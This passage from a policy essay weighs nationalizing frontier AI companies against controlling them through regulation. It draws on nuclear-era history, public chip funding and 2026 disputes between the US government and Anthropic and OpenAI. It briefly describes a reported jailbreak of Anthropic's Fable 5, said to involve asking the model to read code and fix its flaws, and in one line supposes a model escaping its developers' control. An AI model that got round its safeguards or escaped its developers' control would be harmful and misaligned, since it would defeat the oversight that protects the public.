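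Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more ambivalent. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* records an open question session on X at about the time of the dispute, in which he said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He did not think nationalization very likely on the current trajectory, and he wanted a close partnership with governments instead. OpenAI had just won the Pentagon's business, and in the same session someone asked Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, whether its contracts would require it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. "No," Mulligan answered. "We control which models we deploy." Thompson expects governments to refuse companies this independence.

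Karp and Altman know the industry and talk to officials, so their worry is some evidence that a takeover is conceivable. But it is weak evidence that one is coming, because neither described a plan, a budget or a bill.

### Proposals for public ownership

Senator Sanders did have a bill, and in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article, he argued that companies had built AI from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should therefore share in the wealth. Origin still matters in this argument, because Sanders says the public supplied the raw material and the companies took it.

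According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, every company with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI would pay a one-time tax of half its equity, in shares, within 90 days. The definition includes data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, so it extends well beyond the frontier laboratories. A company like Google would have the same 90 days to separate its AI business from the rest. Seven commissioners, no more than four from one party, would vote the public's shares. The President would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Roll Call reported on the bill's text in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) and thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

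Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. But some of the companies lose money, and unless they paid dividends on that scale, the fund would have to sell shares every year and would slowly give up its votes. The office also claims that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would have spent nothing on its shares, but the public would bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

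Trump suggested something similar on June 5, three days after Sanders announced his plan. He said the government might take equity stakes in AI companies, and spoke of making the public partners "in this revolution". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes this to an interest in profit rather than to populism, and notes that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the government already has stakes in about 20 private companies, Lichtenberg reports. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had attacked nationalization hours before Trump spoke. He said it would speed up the merging of corporations and government and could leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system.

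The government's best-known stake is in the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 the administration converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories, into 9.9 percent of Intel at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. The deal shows that a Republican administration has been willing to own part of a large technology company. But it is a weak precedent for taking over an AI company, because Intel agreed to it, the government got less than a tenth of the shares, and it paid with money it had already promised. The government has made no comparable promise to OpenAI or Anthropic that it could convert into shares. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no existing legal mechanism for the stakes Trump had in mind.

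OpenAI suggested a way round this problem. Altman had been pitching a government stake to officials before Sanders went public, and by early July he was offering 5 percent. The company would donate the shares, so the government would not have to buy them, The Next Web (2026) reported. Under the plan, other AI companies would give up similar stakes, but Anthropic, Google and Meta had not agreed. The offer came days after the government delayed one of OpenAI's models. A government that owned shares in OpenAI would lose some money whenever it delayed another, which could make it more reluctant to regulate the company.

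Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait for the companies to fail. They think failure is plausible because a frontier model loses its value within months, the best models are much alike, and open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a little behind. If investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would take them over and split each one in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, with pay in line with the civil service. The computing side would work like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. They point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already run public AI laboratories. Investors have not given up so far, and Anthropic's record share sale came three months after the article.

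The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the most radical proposal. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public could not leave to oligarchs. Many readers thought he was asking for a bailout, and one told him about the large sums France paid to nationalize companies in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He wants to use the Defense Production Act, but its power to put government orders first would give the government a company's output, not its shares. The Constitution's requirement of just compensation would be another obstacle.

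Ackerman is also unsure how dangerous AI is. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, then says that such forecasts may be a way of inflating share prices. He argues that outsiders can't tell whether the danger is real or exaggerated. That uncertainty is a good reason to let public inspectors into the laboratories, but it doesn't justify being certain that they contain a weapon of mass destruction.

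### Buying, taxing and confiscating

These proposals would treat the owners very differently. Imagine someone owns $100 of shares in an AI company, and assume the government's action does not itself change the share price.

| Method | Government's share of the company | What the owner has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a healthy company at the market price | 100% | $100 in cash |
| Buying a company whose shares have fallen by 95% | 100% | $5 in cash |
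| Accepting a donated stake | 5% | $95 in shares |
| Taxing half the equity | 50% | $50 in shares |
| Confiscating the company | 100% | Nothing |

The owner of the failed company does nearly as badly as the owner of the confiscated one, but the market has already destroyed most of the value by the time the government buys what is left. Confiscation takes something that other people would still have paid for. A tax payable in shares is closer to confiscation than to purchase, since the owners get nothing in return for the half they lose. Intel's shareholders, by contrast, gave up part of their company for federal money, although Axios notes that such money was often meant to come without the government taking a stake.

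The methods also give the government different amounts of control. With 5 percent of the votes, it could not stop a release or order a company to lock up its model weights. With half, it could block decisions but not make them alone, because the private shareholders could block them too. Only full ownership would give it the command that the security argument calls for, and that is cheap only after a collapse. A company that investors have written off is less likely to be the rival power that Thompson describes, although a technology can be dangerous without being profitable, as nuclear weapons were. The price would be highest when the company was most powerful, so a government that waited for a low price would probably be buying when it least needed to.

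### AI as industrialization

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, answers Thompson and Aschenbrenner in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He agrees that entrusting superintelligence to private companies is crazy, but he does not see why the Pentagon or the White House would be an improvement, because in his view nobody is qualified for that responsibility.

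Patel objects mainly to the comparison with the bomb. A nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialization, a change that reaches every part of the economy. Industrialization also produced terrible weapons, including aerial bombing, poison gas and eventually the nuclear bomb. By Thompson's logic, a government could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused its terms. Free societies instead banned or regulated particular weapons and left most factories alone. Patel would likewise ban destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and add laws against government abuses, such as mass surveillance.

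His comparison shows that a technology can be enormously important without giving the state a claim to own all of it. Atomic energy became an example in 1954, when Congress opened reactors to private licensees but kept bombs in government hands. The comparison is weaker on how easily the uses can be separated. Poison gas and fertiliser are made in different plants, so an inspector can close one and leave the other open. The same AI model can repair one company's software and break into another's, so a ban on the harmful use depends on someone watching what the model does.

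Patel also objects that Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors. A government that dislikes one company's terms can sign a contract with another, so it is hard to argue that it must override the first company's property rights. Smith replies that several companies with superintelligence would mean several warlords instead of one. Competition helps the government get the technology, which is Patel's concern. Smith is concerned with whether the government can stay in charge of the people who make it, and competition helps with that only if the companies keep each other in check and the government has AI about as good as theirs.

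Patel agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead might let it take over the world, that organisation should not be a private company. But he expects the technology to be much more widely spread than that.

### From danger to ownership

Even if Thompson is right that a powerful government will want to seize frontier AI, that is not evidence that seizing it would work. In 1946 the United States had as strong a motive as any government has had to keep a technology to itself. It also had the plants, the staff and a severe secrecy law, but the Soviet Union still tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Thompson argues against Amodei that it is a mistake to think a few responsible stewards can guarantee safety, because other people have massive incentives to build their own models. They would have the same incentives if the US government were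 the only steward.

Danger alone does not justify public ownership either, because the remedy depends on where the danger comes from. Smith's most vivid example is a teenager who tricks an AI agent into designing a lethal virus and ordering a sample from a laboratory. A nationalized company that sold the same agent to the same teenager would be just as dangerous. The remedy is to restrict what the agent will do and who can use it, and a government can impose those restrictions on a private company. If the danger is that a model escapes its developers' control, a public laboratory that built the same model at the same speed would run the same risk. Public ownership would reduce that risk only if officials were more willing than shareholders to slow development.

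The case for nationalization is stronger when the danger comes from the owners, as in Thompson's hypothetical. Even then, a government would usually try rules and inspections first, and would need to take over the company only if it could not enforce them. The clearest example is Patel's exception, a single company with an insurmountable lead. But a company strong enough to ignore the law might also be strong enough to resist a takeover, so a government relying on a takeover would have to act earlier, while the company was still obeying the rules and the danger was only predicted.

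## The argument that neither technology was purely public or purely private

Some people think nuclear weapons and frontier AI both came from a mixture of public and private work. University physicists worked out how a bomb might function before any government asked them to, and industrial companies built and ran the bomb project's plants. Public money paid for much of the early research on chips, computers and machine learning. Tyler Cowen and Ben Thompson disagree about how much control a government should have over frontier AI, but both start from a simpler history in which the state built the bomb and private companies built AI. If the mixed history is right, a takeover of AI companies might be less of a departure from 1946 than it seems.

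### University physics and its patents

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, at the end of 1938, and none of them was working on a weapon. H.M. Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945), which the British government issued in the week after Hiroshima, trace the discovery back through four decades of published physics from Paris, Montreal, Manchester, Copenhagen and Cambridge. Open publication continued after the war began. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the German-born physicist Rudolf Peierls published a theory of critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in the autumn of 1939. A few months later he and Otto Frisch used the theory to calculate that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235.

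American research also began in universities, several of them private. Columbia started work on chain reactions in January 1939, and the first suggestion of making plutonium in a reactor came from Princeton in May 1940. The federal government's first contribution, early in 1940, was $6,000 for materials at Columbia.

The earliest patents on atomic energy came from private inventors, who assigned them to governments. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, applied for a British patent on the chain reaction in 1934, before anyone knew which element would work. Two years later he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In May 1939 Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris applied for three patents, two on producing energy and one on explosives, and assigned them to the French state's research fund. When part of Joliot's team later wanted to work near the American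 project, American officials worried that it would use its pre-war research to claim patents on reactors.

Scientists also imposed the first secrecy. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, that American-born nuclear physicists were not used to thinking of their science as military. A small group of foreign-born colleagues around Szilard therefore led the early efforts to restrict publication and to get government support. Joliot would not join them and published his measurements in the spring of 1939. Szilard (1940) recorded that Louis Turner of Princeton would, if required, delay his paper on getting energy from the common form of uranium. But in June 1940 two physicists in California published closely related results, and the British government protested. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz reviews, judged that Szilard had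 limited or ambiguous success at best.

AI companies also built on an open literature and later published less of their own work. OpenAI described the design of its early language models in detail, but in 2023 it withheld the size and training method of GPT-4. It cited both safety and competition, a motive Szilard's group lacked because it had no product to protect.

Many of the scientists were not American either. Peierls and Frisch counted as enemy aliens in Britain and could not work on radar. The ministry running the British uranium research was not allowed to employ them, so their universities did. In late 1943 and 1944 Britain moved whole research groups across the Atlantic. Mark Oliphant's team went from Birmingham to Berkeley, and Frisch went to Los Alamos. H.M. Treasury reported that these transfers ended all British work on one method of separating uranium and reduced British research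 in nuclear physics almost to nothing. The American government therefore had help building the bomb, but its main partners were other governments, so this history makes the bomb look more international but not more private.

### The companies that built the plants

DuPont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, did not ask for the job. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a wartime paper between the company and the government, describes in detail how DuPont became involved. In August and September 1942, DuPont lent engineers to the University of Chicago for work that the Army would not describe. It learned about plutonium only in November, when the government asked whether a large plant was feasible. DuPont's staff reviewed the research for three days, stressed that the company had no experience in the field, and reported serious difficulties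 but no fatal obstacle.

The government then asked DuPont to build the plant. The company suggested comparing plutonium with the rival processes first, and three of its employees sat on the five-member committee that did so. When the government asked again in December, DuPont again said it was reluctant, but it signed on December 21 after the government insisted. Its caution was reasonable, since even by the following September laboratories had made only about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and Hanford was supposed to make about a pound a day.

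DuPont worked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and gave up any patents from the work. The government agreed to cover it against losses. A wartime report to the President, held by the National Security Archive, had included a request for special authority because of the project's "unusual and unpredictable hazards". The government bought about 220 square miles for the plant and its village and leased another 400 around them. Other contractors earned more. Union Carbide's subsidiary at first received $75,000 a month, on top of its costs, to run the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Tennessee Eastman received $22,500 a month for the electromagnetic plant, plus a sum for each production unit.

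These companies did much of the work that turned university physics into factories, so it is incomplete to say that the government built the bomb. But they worked for a fee, on government land and with government money, and did not own what they built, however much of the design was theirs. DuPont could not have sold plutonium to another buyer or kept the reactors when its contract ended.

### ICI's attempt to run the British project

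Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's largest chemical company, wanted much more than a fee. Its involvement dated from 1940, when it received a £5,000 order for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that a separation plant would process. It also advised the MAUD Committee, the scientists who studied whether a bomb was possible. The committee's report of July 1941, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, estimated that a plant to separate a kilogram of uranium-235 a day would cost about £5 million, and it relied on ICI's estimate of how long the work would take.

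ICI was at least as interested in atomic power. Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team, had escaped to England in 1940 with 165 litres of heavy water, which could help sustain a controlled chain reaction and was nearly the whole world's supply. In 1941 Halban worked with ICI on using nuclear energy, according to the Wellcome Collection's *MAUD Committee*. That year ICI offered to take charge of developing atomic energy in Britain. The government's scientific advisers thought the technology too important to leave to a private company, and ministers refused.

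The government then recruited people from ICI to run the work. It created a new division in its Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, which it deliberately gave a dull name, the Directorate of Tube Alloys, and put a senior minister, Sir John Anderson, in charge of policy. ICI released its research director, Wallace Akers, to run the division, and another ICI man, Michael Perrin, became his deputy. The company also won the contract to develop the whole diffusion plant, made uranium metal and designed a heavy water plant. H.M. Treasury listed fifteen people on the committee that managed the diffusion work, and ten of them, including Akers and Perrin, came from ICI.

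The contracts kept ownership with the state. Universities gave the government exclusive rights to everything they discovered in the work. Companies gave up every result that applied to atomic energy, though industry could use the same inventions for other purposes. The government decided which uses counted as atomic energy.

Even this arrangement looked too commercial to the Americans, some of whom suspected that Akers was working for ICI's post-war business. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which joined the two countries' projects, Britain gave the United States a veto over British industrial and commercial uses of atomic energy after the war.

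ICI's offer shows that public ownership of atomic energy was a decision and not something the physics required. The government could also refuse the company without taking anything from it, because in 1941 ICI had no plant or customers for atomic energy. Governments had a similar opportunity with AI in the 2010s, when the leading laboratories were small and short of money, but no government tried to use it.

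ICI might not have stayed independent for long in any case. At the wartime exchange rate, £5 million was about $20 million. Oak Ridge cost nearly sixty times as much, although it included a town and more than one separation process. A private owner would probably have needed government money to cover costs on that scale, and the government would have wanted something in return.

### Canada's takeover of Eldorado

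Gilbert LaBine and his brother Charles founded Eldorado in Manitoba as a gold-mining company. In 1930 Gilbert found pitchblende, an ore that contains radium and uranium, on the shore of Great Bear Lake, just south of the Arctic Circle. Eldorado opened a mine there, built a refinery in Ontario and sold radium at $25,000 a gram. Uranium was a by-product. *The Development of the Canadian Uranium Industry* (1962) credits the company with breaking a Belgian monopoly of the radium market but calls it small and unprofitable in these years. The mine closed in 1940.

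The American bomb project revived Eldorado. In July 1942 the company agreed to supply the United States with 350 tons of uranium, and in December it agreed to supply another 500, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *At the Port Radium dock*. On July 15 the Canadian government also issued a secret order setting aside $4.9 million, or about $90 million in 2024 money, to buy a controlling stake in the company. The government secretly bought control that year, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *LaBine, Gilbert*.

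The government then stopped buying Eldorado's shares and took the rest. An order of January 27, 1944 transferred all the shares to the Crown, and the government announced the takeover the next day. Shareholders received $1.35 a share, which the directors accepted as fair. Time's *Radium City* reported in August 1945 that the total came to more than $5 million. When shareholders in Canada and the United States complained, officials told them not to ask questions. Gilbert LaBine stayed on as president until 1947.

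The government explained only after Hiroshima that it had needed to guarantee its supply of uranium. A second reason came out later. Officials suspected that certain financiers had tried to obtain Eldorado's uranium and sell it for private profit, against wartime rules, and that someone had tried to form a cartel with the uranium producers of the Belgian Congo. According to Time's *Suspicions*, the government had appointed a Toronto accountant to investigate, with authority to search the premises of 45 companies and individuals, by force if necessary. Two of the companies sued to stop him.

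Eldorado had already contracted to sell its uranium to the Allies, so the government had other reasons to take over the company besides getting the ore. Ownership let the government decide who else could have the uranium and remove managers and investors it did not trust. Supporters of nationalizing AI use the same reasoning when they say the danger comes from a company's owners.

It is unclear whether $1.35 a share was a fair price. Eldorado made a profit of $280,000 in 1942. If the $5 million covered every share, the government paid about 18 times that profit, which was generous for a mine that had recently shut. But the shareholders, unlike the government, did not know that uranium could make a bomb, so they could not judge what they were losing. However, uranium had become valuable largely because governments were spending so much on the bomb, and it is not obvious that an owner deserves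 to be paid for value that the buyer created. A government taking over an AI company would not have the same advantage in knowledge, because the companies advertise what their technology may do and investors have already included it in the price.

Eldorado is therefore a real but small exception to the claim that the nuclear monopoly only kept what the state had built. The company's price was about a quarter of one percent of what the Manhattan Project had cost by the end of 1945. Canada also acted by wartime order, whereas Congress left uranium mines in private hands when it passed the American law in peacetime. The Canadian government began to privatise the company in 1988 and had sold its last shares in the successor by February 1995, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Eldorado Gold Mines Limited*.

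### Public money in AI

The best case for a public contribution to AI starts with chips. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps, 2026) describes how Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, joined an Army-funded project in 1958 to make electronics smaller. He thought the Army's approach was a dead end and instead built an integrated circuit, which combines many components on one piece of material. The circuit was too expensive for commercial buyers, but the Air Force wanted it because missiles and radios with thousands of soldered connections kept failing. With Air Force support, Texas Instruments built two computers that did the same job, one with 9,000 separate components and the other with 587 integrated circuits. The Air Force then paid the company to manufacture the circuits in quantity.

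The Defense Department and NASA were almost the only customers for chips during the first four years of production, and the Air Force largely paid for Texas Instruments' first advanced factory, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. This complicates Thompson's story about Bob Noyce, who refused to let Intel design chips for the government. Noyce's previous company, Fairchild, had received substantial funding from the National Security Agency. By the time he helped found Intel in 1968, the military had spent years paying to make chips cheaper and more reliable, so he could look for customers elsewhere.

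Public money still mattered at particular points. From 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for software tools that let one company design a chip and another manufacture it. Nvidia, whose processors train many AI models, designs its chips and has other companies make them. In the 1980s DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative tried to create an American AI industry. It advanced parallel computing, in which many processors share one task, but did not produce the autonomous weapons it had promised. In 1997 Intel and other companies formed a consortium at a federal weapons laboratory to develop the light source and optics for a new kind of chip-making machine. A Dutch company, ASML, now sells these machines, which make the chips used for recent AI, for $250 million to $400 million each.

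Universities supplied AI companies with ideas and people. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of reinforcement learning, a way of training software by reward, at the University of Massachusetts, partly with Air Force money. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, which had Canadian public funding, showed in 2012 that a neural network trained on graphics chips could recognise images far better than earlier programs. Google bought the group's small company, and one of its members, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. Federal grants also pay the stipends of many American doctoral students, whom AI companies then hire.

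The four biggest builders of data centres are spending about $2 billion a day this year, so the public contributions can be measured in hours or days of their spending. The figures for the two programmes from the 1980s are in today's money.

| Public contribution | Approximate amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's chip-design programme, 1982 | $340 million in the year | 4 hours |
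| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–93 | $2.7 billion in total | 32 hours |
| National Science Foundation's AI research, recent years | Over $700 million a year | 8 hours |
| Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, 2025 | Up to $800 million in total | 10 hours |
| Chip factory grants under the CHIPS Act, 2022 | $39 billion in total | 20 days |

The comparison understates the importance of the early programmes. A dollar that sustains a new technology when nobody else will fund it can matter more than a thousand dollars from investors who already know it works. The table also leaves out the military's early purchases of chips and decades of general computer science research. But it includes money that wasn't specific to AI. Most of the chip money helped every kind of electronics, and the CHIPS Act grants went to factories that also make chips for cars and phones.

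The government's position has changed greatly since the 1960s. The Defense Department now buys less than 1 percent of the world's chips, according to American Affairs. Kreps accepts that federal research laid the foundations of AI, but argues that private companies developed its most advanced capabilities and that the government is now their customer rather than their sponsor.

### Contribution and title

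Both technologies grew from open research in universities, so the contrast between their origins is overdrawn. They diverged at the expensive stage of development, because whoever paid for it kept the result. That was the government for the bomb and private companies for AI.

Research grants give the government weaker rights than Hanford's contract did. Under the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, a university or company that makes an invention with federal money can usually keep the patent, while the government gets a free licence to use the invention. The licence covers only that invention. If a researcher earns a doctorate on a federal grant and then starts an AI company, the government has no right to shares in the company or title to the models it trains. In 2025 the Pentagon paid to use models that companies had already developed, which gave it no ownership of those companies. If it had hired one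 of them to train a model in a federal data centre, at federal expense and on DuPont's terms, it could have owned the model weights.

The argument that the public has a moral claim, even where it has no legal one, is that taxpayers took an investor's risk without getting an investor's return. Kreps describes the Air Force as underwriting risk by buying integrated circuits when their future was uncertain and commercial buyers stayed away. A private investor who had done the same would have asked for shares. This claim differs from Senator Sanders's argument that AI companies took people's writing without permission, because the taxpayers' money was given willingly.

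That willingness is also the main weakness of the claim. Governments published the research so that anyone could build on it, and they wanted companies to do so, so it is hard to object now that companies have. The claim also covers far too many companies. Banks, carmakers and phone companies all depend on chips that the Air Force helped to make affordable, so a debt for the integrated circuit does not set OpenAI apart from them. People single out AI companies because they may become extraordinarily rich and powerful. That may be a good reason to tax or restrain them, but it does not depend on who funded the research.

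It is also unclear which country's public would collect. Canadian taxpayers supported Hinton's group, and a Dutch company sells the machines that American laboratories helped to develop. The US government already shares in the success of companies it has helped by taxing corporate profits at 21 percent. Someone who thinks that is too little can argue for a higher rate, but the history of research funding does not show what the rate should be, much less justify giving the government half of a company's shares or a vote on what its models may do.

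Public contribution could more plausibly affect the price of a takeover, as it could for patents under the 1946 Act. Canada could have made a similar argument about Eldorado. According to the Government of Canada, a government geologist reported signs of minerals near Great Bear Lake in 1901, and LaBine used the published findings to locate his mine. The government still paid Eldorado's shareholders when it took over the company.

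## The argument for controlling AI companies without owning them

Government control without ownership is already common in American industry. Drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new drug, and federal inspectors work full time at privately owned nuclear power plants. People who favour similar treatment for frontier AI think a government doesn't have to choose between a state monopoly and private freedom. They think it can get most of what it wants through contracts, export rules, security requirements and approval of releases, without settling who deserves to own the companies.

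### Getting what a takeover would get

The 1946 Act's rules on weapons, licences and secrets also support this argument, although people more often cite the Act as a precedent for nationalization.

A government could address most of the worries about frontier AI without owning the companies that build it. To keep models away from rival countries, it can restrict exports, set security standards for model weights and require background checks on staff. It can demand test results to learn what a model can do, and require a licence for release if it fears the model is dangerous. It can also buy access for its military and intelligence agencies.

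Controlling the companies without owning them would also avoid much of the cost of a takeover. Very heavy rules might entitle owners to some compensation, but the government would not have to buy the companies. Customers would keep paying for the data centres, and researchers would keep the shares that give them a reason to stay. Controls would also be easier to reverse. An official can withdraw a licence requirement with a letter, but Canada did not finish selling Eldorado for half a century after nationalizing it.

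The stages in this table come from *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in The Cairo Review. The essay treats seizure as a last resort, after the other stages fail or a crisis begins.

| Stage | What the government can require | American example from another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on large training runs and computing clusters, test results, notice of accidents | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
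| Conditional permission | Approval before training or release, identity checks on customers, limits on publishing weights | Approval of new drugs; identity checks at banks |
| Operational integration | Security clearances, secure sites for some models, computing capacity reserved for the government | Defence contractors |
| Seizure | Transfer of the company to the state | Conrail, formed from bankrupt railways in 1976 |

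The essay predicts that the United States will stop short of seizing AI companies, which will come to resemble defence contractors. It lists four events that could lead Washington to go further: a model with widely recognised dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

So far the government has not gone through the stages in order, which makes them more useful as a list of powers than as a timetable. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that made developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump repealed that order, and companies went back to submitting models voluntarily to a testing centre in the Commerce Department. By the summer of 2026 the government was holding back releases, a power from the second stage, but had not restored the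 compulsory reporting from the first.

The phrase "soft nationalization" can also make ordinary regulation, such as a duty to report test results, sound more drastic than it is. American banks and drug companies have long had that duty without being nationalized. The phrase fits better when officials can direct a particular company's decisions, as they tried to do with Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

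Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while the company insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the models on military terms, and also to declare the company a supply-chain risk. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the armed forces could not do without Claude and the second that Claude was too risky to buy.

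The Pentagon carried out only the second threat, in March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, one on the military's purchases of sensitive systems and the other, from 2018, on supply-chain risks across the federal government. Trump banned the company's products throughout the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop all business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation under the first law on August 27. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

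The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. The restrictions that survived cover the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it might ask the full appeals court to reconsider.

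The government could exclude Anthropic, within limits that judges set, but it did not get Claude on its own terms. It turned to substitutes instead, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for work on classified networks. This fits Dwarkesh Patel's point about competition. A government that owned Anthropic could have dropped the two exceptions, though some staff might have left. The dispute is therefore the best example from 2026 of something ownership would have added.

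The government still had some ties to the company it was punishing. The Cairo Review notes reports from early June that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that Anthropic had placed engineers at the agency.

Ben Thompson had expected Anthropic either to accept a subordinate position or to face destruction. By November neither had happened. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but its record share sale still went ahead.

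### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

Mythos also changed the government's approach to releases. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it said only selected organisations would get access because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

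The order told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses these tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. A draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The process was voluntary for developers, and the order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence.

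The order was narrower than much of the discussion about it suggested. Only hacking ability makes a model "covered", so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not be covered.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public with safeguards against misuse. On June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The department acted under export-control law, which can require a licence to send a technology abroad and treats showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". The order therefore applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

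Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality, so a rule about foreigners took two commercial products off the market. The rule was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies that had built the models into their own software.

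The letter did not give a specific reason. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which other companies' models could also do. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, and the government has not published its evidence. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, had alerted officials. If those reports are right, a supplier helped start the process that took Anthropic's best product off the market.

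Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The government had obtained security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On June 26 the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The government issued no order this time, but Sam Altman said it had asked for the limited release, which he called "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

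Within a month the government had held back the newest models of two leading companies with only a letter and a request, without buying shares or waiting for Congress. This is strong evidence that a state can control frontier AI without owning it. The government could hardly have taken Fable off the market faster if it had owned Anthropic.

The evidence that such control would last is weaker. The export controls lasted 18 days and the limits on GPT-5.6 lasted 12, so both companies could reasonably prefer cooperating to suing. A company facing a permanent ban might fight it in court, or check its users' nationality and keep selling to Americans.

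### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics with very different politics have described the result in almost the same words. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called it a de facto involuntary regime of licensing or preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In August, Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licence but that the steps together amount to one. Companies that have seen Fable disappear will treat the next request as an order.

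Conner calls this a stark contradiction of the June order. It goes against the order's spirit, but the disclaimer covered only one section of the order, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate law. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The government could cite export control law as that basis, but nobody tested whether the law allowed this, because Anthropic complied.

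The 1946 Act set up much more orderly control. The Senate confirmed the five members of the Commission, who had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". The law that made restricted data secret was itself public.

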